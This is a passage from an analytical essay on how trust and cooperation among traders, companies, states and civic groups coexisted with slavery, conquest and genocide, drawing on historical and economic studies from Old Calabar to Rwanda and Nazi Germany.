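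Old Town's people still had some protection that captives from inland villages lacked, because they had friends abroad to write to. One captain sold two of the king's relatives, Little Ephraim and Ancona Robin John, in the Caribbean. Their family wrote to a merchant in Bristol, who helped the two men get home seven years after the massacre.

Most of the killing served trade, but some of it also required the killers to give something up. Willy Honesty wanted two of the Old Town men whom the captains had seized, and he gave a captive for each. In one case he let the captain choose the best man in his canoe. Honesty's men then beheaded the two Old Town men. This is close to A paying for the fire. But the dead men were rivals, and removing them may have been worth more to Honesty than the captives he gave up, so the killings were not clearly a use of surplus.

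The profits could be used for any purpose. Lace's son used money from the slave trade to build a law practice, which Sweet identifies as the origin of a corporation that now takes in nearly $1 billion a year.

Imbua argues in *Old Calabar merchants and the off-shore British community, 1650–1750* that the Efik middlemen gained enormously from working with the British and were not merely helpless victims. That is a good reason not to treat Africa as one side of the bargain and Europe as the other. But the partners still cooperated at the expense of outsiders, because the merchants did not represent the people they sold, and those people received none of the money. The merchants' success in cooperating across differences of language and culture makes the case stronger, since they trusted partners from across an ocean but did not extend that trust to villagers a few days upriver.

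### Credit across the Sahara

Slave traders in the Sahara relied more on partnerships and reputation than on pledges. *Trust in God, but tie your camel first* (Prange, 2006) studies the routes that carried captives from south of the desert to North Africa between the fourteenth and nineteenth centuries. A merchant might send goods with an agent who would be away for months, and no government could enforce a contract along the whole route.

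Merchants therefore placed partners and relatives in the towns where caravans stopped. One family had branches in Tlemcen near the Mediterranean, in the oasis of Sijilmasa and in Walata on the desert's southern edge. The Sijilmasa branch wrote to the others about prices and other merchants' conduct. The towns were few and their merchants knew one another, so a cheat could expect to lose future business in all of them. A shared religion and law helped, but Prange thinks faith alone could not keep merchants honest without the fear of exclusion. He draws on Greif's account of the Maghribi traders, and the surviving sources contain few figures for costs or profits, so it is uncertain how much this fear deterred cheating in the Sahara.

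Traders in a caravan also cooperated in setting prices. The arrival of hundreds of people with the same goods could ruin the market, so the traders had an interest in agreeing on a minimum price. They had less control over the cost of hiring camels and guides from the desert's nomads. Prange infers from the captives' dreadful condition, and from how often caravans ran out of food and water, that traders saved money on provisions instead.

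The traveller Leo Africanus described how credit directly financed slave raids. In the early sixteenth century, merchants sold horses on credit to the king of Borno, near Lake Chad, for 15 to 20 slaves each. The king then went to war to capture the slaves, presumably using the same horses. His creditors waited at his palace for up to three months, or up to a year if the first campaign brought in too few captives. Some of them resolved never to bring him horses again because of the delay, punishing a bad debtor as reputation theory predicts.

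A few enslaved people gained from the traders' need for trust. Some masters educated young slaves in religion and commerce and sent them across the desert with gold or goods, even to the countries where the slaves had been born. These agents could trade for themselves and hope for freedom, and many kept working with their former owners after being freed. Prange thinks these prospects gave them a reason to be loyal. They were treated better when they had something to offer and a chance to run away with it, but most captives had neither. Some of the agents bought and sold slaves themselves.

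The traders sought profit, as did the captains at Old Calabar. Both trades are strong evidence that a merchant could keep his word for a lifetime, for excellent instrumental reasons, and still destroy the lives of people outside the bargain. Neither is good evidence that merchants wanted captives to suffer.

### The Dutch East India Company at Banda

The Dutch East India Company depended on a different kind of trust. Investors had to fund voyages that took years and leave their money with directors they could hardly supervise. In 1602 they subscribed about 6.4 million guilders. The Dutch States General gave the Company a monopoly on Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope and the right to sign treaties, build forts and wage war.

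Under the charter, investors could withdraw their money after ten years. But in 1612 the government let the directors keep it, and from then on an investor who wanted to leave had to sell his shares. Oscar Gelderblom, Abe de Jong and Joost Jonker argue in *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation* (2013) that nobody planned this, and that the directors and the government made changes one at a time as the strains of the Asian trade exposed flaws in the original design. The directors did not always treat investors well. They paid no dividend until 1610, and shareholders complained about being denied proper accounts.

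Permanent capital, which a company never has to pay back to its investors, makes slow projects affordable. Suppose that a project, whether conquering an island or building a lighthouse, costs 100 and brings in 15 a year. Partners who must divide everything after three years would lose 55, so they would not attempt it, but a company with permanent capital would make a profit from the seventh year on.

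Tradable shares also weaken one check on what a company does. A merchant loses business when a trader stops dealing with him in protest, but when a shareholder sells in protest, a less scrupulous buyer takes his place and the company keeps the money. In the early years of the Dutch East India Company, some Mennonite investors, who rejected violence, sold their shares because they objected to profiting from a Portuguese ship that a Dutch captain had captured.

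The Banda Islands, in what is now eastern Indonesia, were then the world's only source of nutmeg and mace. They had no king, and leading merchants called *orang kaya* ran most of their affairs. From 1602 some of these men signed contracts to sell their spices only to the Dutch. But the islands depended on Asian traders for rice, sago and cloth, while the Dutch brought too little food and paid low prices. The islanders kept selling to Asian and English merchants. Historians doubt that all the signatories understood the contracts as the Dutch did, or had the power to bind everyone else. In 1609 islanders killed a Dutch admiral, Pieter Verhoeff, and dozens of his men after he landed to build a fort.

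In 1621 the Company's governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, came with a fleet and about 2,000 men. They conquered Lonthor, the largest island, burned villages and drove many of the inhabitants into the hills, where they starved. Japanese mercenaries in the Company's service beheaded more than 40 of the *orang kaya*. A common estimate is that about 15,000 people lived on the islands before the conquest and only about 1,000 afterwards. Some of the others escaped by boat, and the Company shipped hundreds to Batavia, now Jakarta, as slaves. The historian Hans Straver estimates that Lonthor had no more than 5,000 people, of whom about 2,500 died of hunger and disease and 1,700 became slaves.

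The Company justified the conquest by citing the broken contracts and the killing of Verhoeff. Coen had also told the directors in 1614 that "we cannot carry on trade without war nor war without trade". The directors had wanted control of the islands, but the harshness of the conquest troubled them, and they warned that it would earn the Company fear and no goodwill. They still kept the islands, and the Company divided the nutmeg groves into plots, gave the plots to Dutch settlers, and brought in slaves from elsewhere to work them.

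The contracts may have harmed the islanders more than having no contract would have. Without one, they could have sold to other buyers without breaking a promise to the Company. Once they had signed, those sales became a breach, and the Company's officials could see themselves as enforcing an agreement. Maghribi traders likewise felt free to cheat a man whom others had accused of cheating.

The islanders had something the Company badly wanted, so they were not outsiders in the strict sense. They were more like Little, whom Big burns because the fire is worth more to him than anything Little could give. Slaves could grow nutmeg as well as the trees' owners could, and once the Company had enough soldiers it no longer needed the islanders' consent. The conquest was mainly for profit, although Coen had been on Verhoeff's voyage and may also have wanted revenge.

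### A government that people would lend to

In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast describe how a state became a reliable partner. England's Stuart kings had often forced people to lend to them and then repaid them late or not at all. In 1672 Charles II suspended payments on more than £1 million of debt. Since nobody could make a king pay, lenders charged high interest or refused to lend.

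The revolution of 1688 gave Parliament firm control over taxes, and judges became harder for the king to dismiss. Many of the government's lenders had close ties to members of Parliament, whose consent the king would have needed to default. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest on new loans fell from as much as 14 per cent in the early 1690s to about 3 per cent in the 1730s. With £140,000 a year to spend on interest, a government can borrow almost £4.7 million at 3 per cent, compared with £1 million at 14 per cent.

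Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh find in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006) that Britain's borrowing costs stayed high for decades after 1688 and rose and fell with its fortunes in war. The new constitution therefore did not reassure lenders at once. But few historians doubt that eighteenth-century Britain could borrow far more than its size would suggest.

The same shift of power from king to Parliament enlarged the slave trade, as William Pettigrew shows in *Freedom's Debt* (2013). In 1672 Charles II had given the Royal African Company a monopoly of English trade with West Africa, including the slave trade. The company relied on royal authority to seize competitors' ships. After 1688 that authority was weak, and independent merchants petitioned Parliament to open the trade, arguing that free-born Englishmen had a right to trade in Africa. In 1698 Parliament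 let them in if they paid a 10 per cent duty to maintain the company's forts, and in 1712 it let the duty lapse.

The company shipped about 5,000 people a year in the 1680s, and British ships carried more than 20,000 a year between 1726 and 1750. Pettigrew argues that opening the trade gave American planters a dependable supply of slaves and helped entrench slavery in America. A king who could grant and enforce monopolies at will would have been a worse partner for English merchants and might have kept the trade smaller. The Africans on the ships could not vote, petition or sell bonds, so a government that listened more carefully to people with these powers could make the Africans worse off.

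Edward Colston's case shows that the source of money does little to determine its use. He profited from the enslavement of outsiders as a leading member of the Royal African Company, and was its deputy governor in 1689 and 1690. He gave large sums from his surplus to schools, almshouses and hospitals, especially in Bristol, to help people who could not repay him.

### Whether the institutions mattered

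People enslaved and killed outsiders long before they had joint-stock companies or parliaments, so perhaps pledges, partnerships and credit were incidental to these crimes. *The Business of Slaving* (Lovejoy and Richardson, 2001) found that European merchants used pawns in many parts of western Africa but not everywhere. At Bonny, a port near Old Calabar that eventually exported more captives, the king's power to make debtors pay seems to have served the same purpose. Portuguese and Brazilian ships carried more captives across the Atlantic than British ships did, without anything like the settlement of 1688. Growing demand for sugar would have enlarged the slave trade under many kinds of institutions.

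Traders could less easily do without a way to secure credit. Quartz's *Paper: British financial innovation helped slavery flourish* mentions the merchant Edgar Corrie, who thought that getting paid from America was the greatest risk in the slave trade, above the danger that captives would die on the way. Captains had often come home with planters' promises to pay, which might prove worthless. Later, British financiers guaranteed bills of exchange that a captain could bring back on the same ship and turn into cash. The historian Nicholas Radburn argues that these guarantees helped the British trade to flourish. A trader who is sure of being paid can borrow more and send out his next ship sooner.

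After 1807, Ekpe's rules for collecting debts helped British merchants buy palm oil at Old Calabar. Enslaved people still did much of the work of supplying the oil, but the same rules would have secured debts for almost anything.

In any case, the argument about surplus requires only that trustworthy partners could commit these atrocities, not that trust caused them.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

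Between 1791 and 1805 British ships carried 52 per cent of the captives who crossed the Atlantic. In 1807 Parliament banned the British slave trade, and for the next 60 years British governments tried to stop everyone else's. They bribed other states, pressed them into treaties that allowed searches at sea, and stationed warships off Africa and the Americas. In 1850 they fought a short war with Brazil. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They count only actions that people justify on moral grounds and that, on balance, harm the material interests of the acting state's citizens.

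Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, mainly of disease, and that the campaign cost an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. For comparison, rich countries gave 0.23 per cent of their output in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. The items in their table add up to 1.95 per cent rather than 1.78. The difference equals the entry for reduced exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the goods that Britons had sold to slave traders.

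Only a small part of this was money spent. Patrols, courts and diplomacy cost 0.05 per cent of national income a year, and compensating slave owners cost 0.09 per cent. Most of the rest was income Britons gave up, such as profits from the slave trade and exports to the West Indies, or extra money they paid for sugar. Ships and capital that left the slave trade could earn something elsewhere, so the true loss depends on how much less they earned there. Even so, many Britons accepted losses they could foresee. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose sales in Africa.

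The government used its credit for this purpose too. When Parliament voted in 1833 to free the slaves in most British colonies, it granted their owners £20 million, in effect paying them to stop causing harm, and gave the slaves nothing. Britain already owed about £800 million, more than twice its yearly output, but in 1835 the government was able to borrow £15 million of the compensation from a group led by Nathan Rothschild and Moses Montefiore. Investors bought the debt because they trusted the British state to repay them, as earlier investors had when it borrowed for war.

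People also petitioned Parliament both for and against the slave trade. Independent merchants asked it in the 1690s to open the trade, and in 1791 and 1792 campaigners sent it 519 petitions to end the trade, with about 390,000 signatures. A reform of 1832 changed the constitution by giving more people the vote, but Parliament passed the ban of 1807 under much the same rules as the act of 1698.

The change was in what some influential people wanted. Kaufmann and Pape trace the campaign mainly to Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, and to evangelicals in the Church of England. By the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons already thought slavery was wrong, but few did anything about it. The Dissenters saw slavery as part of a wider corruption that included the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church, which barred Dissenters from universities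 and many offices. Ending slavery abroad was part of their plan to reform England.

Many of the Dissenters also feared that God would punish the whole nation for the slave trade. To someone who believes this, enslaved people are not strictly outsiders, because a God who sees everything and can punish the cooperators acts on the slaves' behalf. Sparing them is then partly a matter of prudence, as premise 1 allows. But needing reliable partners would not lead anyone to believe that God cared about slaves. The Dissenters got that belief from their religion, and many other Christians had traded in slaves without fear of punishment.

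The Dissenters were never a majority, but they got their way because the main parties were closely matched and needed their support. In 1807 some conservatives hoped that abolition would make Parliament look responsive at less risk to themselves than electoral reform. After 1832 Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters. Kaufmann and Pape call the resulting deals "saintly logrolls", because politicians with other aims had to back the moral cause and could get little in return except the campaigners' approval.

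Whether the campaign counts as a use of surplus therefore depends on whose resources we consider. A minister who needed Dissenters' votes to stay in office had to pay for the patrols, so they were part of his cost of keeping partners. The Dissenters had no such need. They paid higher sugar prices and taxes like everyone else, and Kaufmann and Pape find no material gain large enough to make up for it. Bargaining turned their wishes into policy, just as A may spare C's village because B insists, but it did not create those wishes.

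French and American observers thought Britain's suppression of the slave trade was a cover for controlling the seas. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar colonies were already in decline and that abolition suited British capitalism. Kaufmann and Pape reply that the slave trade and West Indian sugar were both flourishing in 1805. Over the next 35 years, British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter, while production in rival slave economies more than tripled. The naval bases in West Africa were far from the important sea routes and brought little trade. Britain later used some of them to colonize the region, but nobody could have counted on that in 1807.

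The planters more plausibly gained from suppression, because it denied slaves to their competitors in Cuba and Brazil. But they had little political influence by the late 1830s, when British pressure on those countries became intense. Ministers did gain votes and legitimacy, and the campaign became a matter of national prestige, so self-interest helped keep it going. Self-interest explains less well why voters rewarded politicians for a policy that made voters poorer.

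The sacrifice also had limits. From 1835 to 1846, duties protecting British colonial sugar cost consumers at least £5 million a year. Parliament then began to equalize the duties, and Britons bought more of the cheaper sugar that slaves grew in Cuba and Brazil. Throughout these years, British mills ran largely on cotton that enslaved people picked in the United States.

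## Civic associations, state capacity and mass killing

Histories of particular atrocities show that people who cooperate well can destroy outsiders, but not whether they do so more often than people who cooperate badly. Economists have tried to find out by comparing towns or villages within one country. These places had the same national rulers, but some had more of the clubs, meetings or habits of obedience that help people act together.

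### Clubs and recruitment to the Nazi Party

Political scientists often regard clubs as good for democracy, because members learn to trust people outside their families and organize with them. In *Bowling for Fascism*, Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) tested whether clubs had helped to destroy German democracy. They searched German archives for town directories from the 1920s and counted 22,127 associations in 229 towns and cities, leaving out political and religious groups. Nearly half were sports clubs, choirs, gymnastics clubs and animal breeders' societies. They then matched the towns with a sample of Nazi Party membership cards, which included 9,169 people who had joined in those towns between 1925 and January 1933.

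In towns with more clubs per person than the median town, about 35 in every 1,000 inhabitants joined the Nazi Party, compared with 28 elsewhere. Other differences between towns could explain part of this gap. Industrial workers, for instance, were slower to join the Nazis and also formed fewer clubs. After Satyanath and colleagues adjusted for religion, occupation and population, a town one standard deviation above average in clubs per person (roughly the top sixth) was still a quarter of a standard deviation above average in new party members.

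Nazi Party members used clubs to reach people who already knew them. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, was active in two gymnastics clubs when he joined the party in 1929, and he recruited many new members there. Another man had thought the Nazis were a gang of criminals until he learned that a quiet colleague he admired was one of their local leaders. The colleague's good reputation made the party seem respectable, though it had nothing to do with how he would treat Jews.

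Clubs for chess, hiking, music and similar hobbies predicted Nazi Party recruitment almost as well as military associations. The political scientist Robert Putnam distinguished "bonding" associations, which keep similar people together, from "bridging" ones, which mix people from different backgrounds, and he expected only bonding associations to do harm. Satyanath and colleagues found that both predicted recruitment. But the clubs they classed as bridging were open to people of different incomes and social ranks, and the directories do not show how many had Jewish members. Jews made up less than 1 per cent of the population of these towns, so a chess club could have members from every class and no Jewish members.

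The effect of clubs also varied with regional politics. Satyanath and colleagues measured how stable each German state's government was by how long the same government and the same party stayed in office, and how often a party loyal to the republic was in power. They analysed Prussia separately because it contained about half the towns. In the less stable states outside Prussia, towns with one standard deviation more clubs had 0.44 standard deviations more party entry. In the more stable ones there was no link, and in Prussia, which was also stable, the link was weak and could have been due to chance.

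Satyanath and colleagues conclude that working institutions can limit the harmful effects of civic life. But Prussia's government also cracked down on the Nazis' storm troopers, banned political uniforms and stopped Hitler from speaking in public for long periods. Clubs may have helped the Nazis less there because recruiting was harder, not because club members had more faith in democracy.

Clubs were not distributed at random, either, and the estimate falls by almost half when only towns in the same state are compared. Satyanath and colleagues checked whether clubs simply reflected old hatreds. Towns that had attacked their Jewish residents during the Black Death were more likely to see such attacks again in the 1920s, but did not have more clubs. Towns with many gymnasts and singers in the 1860s, when those movements were mostly liberal, also had more people join the Nazis sixty years later.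 Both findings make it more likely that the clubs themselves helped the party.

Communists, by contrast, won a smaller share of the vote where there were more clubs, perhaps because most clubs were middle-class. Clubs therefore seem to have spread ideas that their members were already inclined to accept. Relative to the Nazi Party's total vote, they mattered most while the party was small. A one-standard-deviation increase in clubs was associated with a Nazi vote share 0.9 percentage points higher in 1928, when the party averaged 3.4 per cent in these towns, and 1.4 points higher in March 1933, when it averaged 40 per cent.

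The study measures recruitment and votes, not persecution. The clubs helped bring to power a government that later chose to commit mass murder. But many who joined the party before 1933 did not know it would build death camps, and most of the killing took place outside Germany, where the density of German clubs made no difference.

### Compulsory meetings in Rwanda

In Rwanda, the researchers could study the killing itself. From April to July 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians murdered between 500,000 and a million people, mostly from the Tutsi minority. The political scientist Scott Straus estimates that at least 14 to 17 per cent of adult men from the Hutu majority took part.

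In the years before the Rwandan genocide, the government required citizens to spend every Saturday on community work, known as *umuganda*, and at political meetings. These meetings may have prepared people to kill together. But officials may have held more of them in places that were already hostile to Tutsi, so comparing places with many and few meetings would not reliably show whether the meetings contributed to the killing. *Preparing for Genocide* (Bonnier, Poulsen and colleagues, 2015) instead uses Saturday rainfall to estimate their effect, because rain disrupted the meetings and officials could not control where it fell.

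They found that civilian participation in the genocide was 16 per cent lower where the number of rainy Saturdays had been one standard deviation higher. In an earlier version, Bonnier and colleagues estimated a 5 per cent reduction for each additional rainy Saturday. They found no significant effect of rain on any other day of the week. If rain had affected the killing in other ways, such as by ruining harvests, rain on those days should have mattered too.

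The result came entirely from areas run by parties that favoured Hutu power. Where opposition parties governed, there are signs that the reverse happened and more people joined the killing after rainier Saturdays. Bonnier and colleagues suggest that local leaders there used the meetings to overcome hatred. This evidence is weaker, and areas that elected or attracted opposition politicians may have differed in other ways. If it is right, the compulsory meetings could increase or reduce participation in the killing, depending on who ran them.

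Later Rwandan governments used Saturday meetings to promote public health. *Dictating Development* studies a reform that rewarded local leaders for meeting government targets, including for the use of contraceptives and mosquito nets, neither of which was popular. After the reform, a rainy Saturday reduced the chance that someone would adopt contraception that month by 18 per cent and the chance of acquiring a net by 10 per cent. Before the reform, rain on Saturdays made no difference to either, presumably because leaders had no reason to promote contraceptives or nets.

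Weather data cannot show what happened at the meetings. People might have come to hate Tutsi, learned which neighbours would join an attack, or got used to turning up when officials called. Organizers also had to reach the villages when the killing began. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, Thorsten Rogall found that heavy rain during the genocide kept militias off Rwanda's dirt roads, and that fewer civilians took part in the killing in areas the militias could not easily reach.

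### Villages with a long history of obedience

Heldring (2019), in *The Origins of Violence in Rwanda*, traced the willingness to follow such orders to the Nyiginya kingdom, which began in a small part of central Rwanda and spread between 1700 and 1897 to roughly the country's present borders. The kingdom had no written laws, and chiefs backed by the king's army collected food and labour from their kin. Heldring supposed that people who had lived longer under this system had taught their children to obey, and that the habit persisted after the kingdom ended.

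To test this, he compared 1,449 local areas that had joined the kingdom at different times, using the records of village courts that later tried people for the genocide. On average, the number of people prosecuted for organizing or carrying out violence equalled about 8 per cent of an area's 1991 population. An additional century under the kingdom added about 3 percentage points to this share. When he used only the differences in the timing of conquest that were due to an area's distance from Nyanza, an early capital, the estimate rose to 8 points, which would double the average.

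Between 1990 and 1993, however, the government was fighting rebels and wanted people to stay loyal. After the genocide, a new government fought the defeated militias. Across both periods, Heldring found 37 per cent fewer violent incidents for each additional century under the kingdom. The effect was stronger before 1994 than afterwards, when many villages no longer had the same people because the genocide had displaced about half the population. The abstract of the published version, Heldring (2020), mentions the lower violence only for the earlier period.

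If places near the old capital were simply more violent, they should have been more violent throughout, so the reversal counts against that explanation. Geography could still produce part of the pattern, because the old heartland and most of the Tutsi population were in the south, while the rebels invaded from the north. Heldring allowed for distances to the border and to the modern capital, and for the share of Tutsi in each area. Prosecutions might also be more common where people cooperate more readily with courts, although he got similar results from other records of the killing.

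An experiment by Heldring gives more direct evidence of obedience. Heldring recruited 420 people from villages on either side of an abandoned border. The villages on one side had joined the kingdom about a century before those on the other. Each participant sat alone with thirty pairs of coins, worth about a week's wages, and tossed another coin for each pair. They were supposed to put one coin of the pair in an envelope for the government if the toss came up heads, and could keep both if it came up tails. Nobody else could see the tosses, so no one could be proved to have cheated. People on the side with the longer history of state rule gave about 13 per cent more to the government.

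They were not significantly more trusting, or more generous to officials when no rule required them to give. This suggests that the kingdom left behind a willingness to follow orders rather than a general readiness to cooperate. Where people grew up mattered more than where they lived now, as one would expect if parents had passed the habit on. But only about 44 participants had moved from one side to the other, so the test is small.

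Heldring's earlier paper, *State Capacity and Violence*, treated how long a district had been in the kingdom as a sign of the modern state's capacity there. He now argues that it reflects obedience, because local government is no stronger today in districts that were in the kingdom longer. The same link between history and killing can therefore fit quite different accounts of why people killed. The link also may not hold elsewhere, since the Kuba Kingdom seems to have had the opposite effect on its subjects' descendants.

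If Heldring is right about obedience, his results complicate premise 4, that cooperating does not itself supply final goals. Someone who gives money to the government when nobody could catch them keeping it seems to value obedience for its own sake, perhaps because their ancestors obeyed out of fear. But someone who wants to obey leaves the choice between the hospital and the fire to whoever gives the orders. Heldring also found that women in villages with a long history of state rule suffered less violence from their partners in 2014, after a new constitution had made such violence a crime.

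### What the killers gained and what they gave up

People can kill efficiently without spending surplus resources on it. The hardliners who planned the Rwandan genocide wanted to keep power and believed that killing the Tutsi would destroy the rebels' base of support. Their followers could take the victims' property. Local organizers called men together every morning, told them whom to attack, and fined those who missed a day. A villager who joined in to avoid trouble was like the trader who must help trample C's crops or lose his partner, so what he gave up was not surplus.

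The Holocaust is closer to A's fire than to an atrocity for profit, because much of the killing gained the perpetrators little that they could not have got through robbery or forced labour alone. Historians disagree about how much they lost by it.

Germany's railways carried about half of the six million victims of the Holocaust to their deaths. In *A Public Enterprise in the Service of Mass Murder* (2001), the historian Alfred Mierzejewski showed that these transports were a tiny share of railway traffic. They used about 2,000 trains over some three years, or about two a day, when the railways ran more than 20,000 trains a day, so roughly one train in 10,000 was a deportation train. Deportation trains ran more often in some periods, such as the spring and summer of 1944, when 147 trains took more than 400,000 Jews from Hungary in about eight weeks.

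The railways usually gave military traffic priority over deportations. In the summer of 1942, they suspended deportation trains in occupied Poland because of the German offensive in the Soviet Union. Heinrich Himmler's office intervened, and from 22 July a daily train carried 5,000 Jews from Warsaw to the death camp at Treblinka. These trains largely used capacity left over after the army's needs were met, which makes them a fairly clear case of surplus. The SS paid the victims' fares, often with money it had taken from them.

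Historians have argued more fiercely about plunder. In *Hitler's Beneficiaries*, first published in German in 2005, Götz Aly argued that the Nazi government bought ordinary Germans' loyalty with goods and welfare at the expense of Jews and occupied countries. He calculated that foreigners, forced labourers and Jews supplied about two thirds of the war revenue that Germany raised without borrowing. The economic historian Adam Tooze replied that Aly had left out the huge sums the state borrowed from its own citizens, and that Germans had therefore borne most of the cost. Others, including Hans-Ulrich Wehler, thought Aly focused so much on money that he gave ideology too little weight.

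Aly estimated that the property taken from Jews throughout Europe was worth 15 to 20 billion Reichsmarks, which is only a few per cent of what Germany spent on the war. Many people, from ministers to neighbours who bought cheap furniture, had a stake in the robbery. Killing the owners ensured that they could not reclaim their belongings. But a government that wanted only property could have taken it and put the owners to work instead of killing them.

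Germany badly needed workers and was bringing in millions of foreigners to replace men at the front. In September 1942 Curt von Gienanth, the army's commander in occupied central Poland, warned that 300,000 of the industrial workers there were Jews, 100,000 of them skilled, and that removing them too quickly would damage the war effort. He lost his post, and Himmler threatened anyone who used arms production as an excuse to protect Jews. In November 1943 the SS shot about 42,000 Jewish prisoners in the Lublin district in two days. Many of them had been working for German industry.

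Economic aims still affected who died and when. At Auschwitz, the SS kept some prisoners alive to work, usually in conditions that soon killed them. The historian Christian Gerlach argues that food shortages led officials to speed up the killing in 1942. Ulrich Herbert, in *Labour and Extermination* (1993), accepts that German officials often wanted Jewish labour, but concludes that ideology prevailed when it conflicted with the demand for labour.

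Nazi leaders also claimed that Jews had caused Germany's defeat in 1918 and were directing its enemies. Anyone who believed these false claims could regard murder as a means of winning the war, and so have an instrumental motive for it. But this motive does little to explain the killing of small children, or why, in July 1944, with German armies in retreat, officials sent more than 1,700 Jews from the Greek islands of Rhodes and Kos on a journey of several weeks to Auschwitz.

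The trains mostly used resources that Germany could spare, but it needed the skilled workers to sustain itself. The Nazis wanted to kill Jews so much that they gave up resources they needed. Generals, railway officials and ministries mostly kept cooperating during the killing because each could do its job and get what it wanted from the others. Gienanth's protest shows that a partner could object on practical grounds, but he had too little power to impose consequences that would deter those who supported killing the workers.

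### Ties between Hindus and Muslims in India

Other evidence suggests that associations can prevent violence. The political scientist Ashutosh Varshney compared Indian cities in *Ethnic Conflict and Civic Life* (2002). He and Steven Wilkinson had used newspaper reports to record Hindu-Muslim riots from 1950 to 1995. Eight cities, with about 18 per cent of India's urban population, accounted for nearly half of the deaths. Many other cities also had both religions and the same national politics, so Varshney matched three violent cities with three peaceful ones that had similar proportions of Muslims.

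One pair was Aligarh, where riots were common, and Calicut, where they were not. More than a third of each city's population was Muslim. About 83 per cent of the people Varshney surveyed in Calicut said that Hindus and Muslims often ate together, compared with 54 per cent in Aligarh. Calicut's business associations, unions and clubs also had members from both religions. When rumours spread, members could check them with one another and help the police keep order. In Aligarh in 1990, local newspapers printed a false story that Muslims had murdered Hindu patients in a hospital, and few organizations had both Hindu and Muslim members who could contradict it.

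Varshney thinks that associations with both Hindu and Muslim members withstand a crisis better than friendships between neighbours, especially in large cities, where most people do not know each other. Someone whose business or union depends on both groups loses money or influence in a riot. Muslims in a city with such associations are not outsiders in the strict sense, because harming them would also hurt their Hindu partners.

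Three pairs of cities cannot show that mixed associations prevent riots, because people may form these associations where a city is already peaceful, and riots may destroy them. In *Votes and Violence* (2004), Wilkinson gives more weight to politics. Indian state governments control the police and can usually stop a riot, and he found that they are more willing to do so when they need Muslim votes. His explanation also depends on Muslims having something to offer, but to politicians rather than to their neighbours.

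### Which ties protect potential victims

Many German clubs crossed lines of class, but few non-Jewish Germans depended on Jews as fellow members of anything. Marriage was an important exception. Most Jews still living openly in Germany at the end of the war had non-Jewish husbands or wives. In early 1943, after the police arrested many Jewish husbands of non-Jewish women in Berlin, the wives protested in Rosenstrasse until the men were released. Nathan Stoltzfus argues that the protest saved the men, while Wolf Gruner thinks the police had not planned to deport them. Either way, the government had long treated these couples more cautiously, partly to avoid upsetting their non-Jewish relatives.

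Rwanda shows that ties to potential victims may not be enough to protect them. Hutu and Tutsi spoke the same language, lived in the same villages and often married each other, yet many victims died at the hands of neighbours, colleagues or relatives. Friendship gave people a reason to protect someone, but militias and officials could punish them for doing so. The possible difference between Rwandan areas run by Hutu-power parties and those run by the opposition fits this explanation, as does Wilkinson's evidence about the Indian police. Ties across groups seem to protect people best when those in authority also want peace, or at least do not punish people for keeping it.

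### Why the data do not reveal goals

These studies count club memberships, prosecutions, rainy days and riots, but none measures what people wanted for its own sake. Suppose three men join an attack, each with a motive strong enough to outweigh the effort and danger. One hates the victims and wants them dead. Another has nothing against them but would be fined and lose friends if he stayed at home. The third expects to steal a cow. Court records would list each man as one participant, whatever his motive.

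Without fines, the second man would stay at home. The third would stay at home if the victims had no cows, and the first would attack in either case. To tell the men apart, researchers would need to see what each did without the fines or the cows. Rain on a Saturday changes several things at once, including what people hear, whom they meet and what they expect others to do, so it shows that meetings mattered but not which of the three men they affected.

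Researchers can also ask perpetrators about their motives. Straus interviewed 209 men in prison for their part in the Rwandan genocide, and 45 per cent gave pressure from other Hutu or obedience as their reason. But a convicted killer may prefer to blame his orders, and may no longer remember how much he hated his neighbours at the time. Heldring's experiment avoids this problem because it records what people do with money in private. However, it measures how much they will give up to follow a tax rule, and someone who would give up money because the government asked might still refuse to kill.
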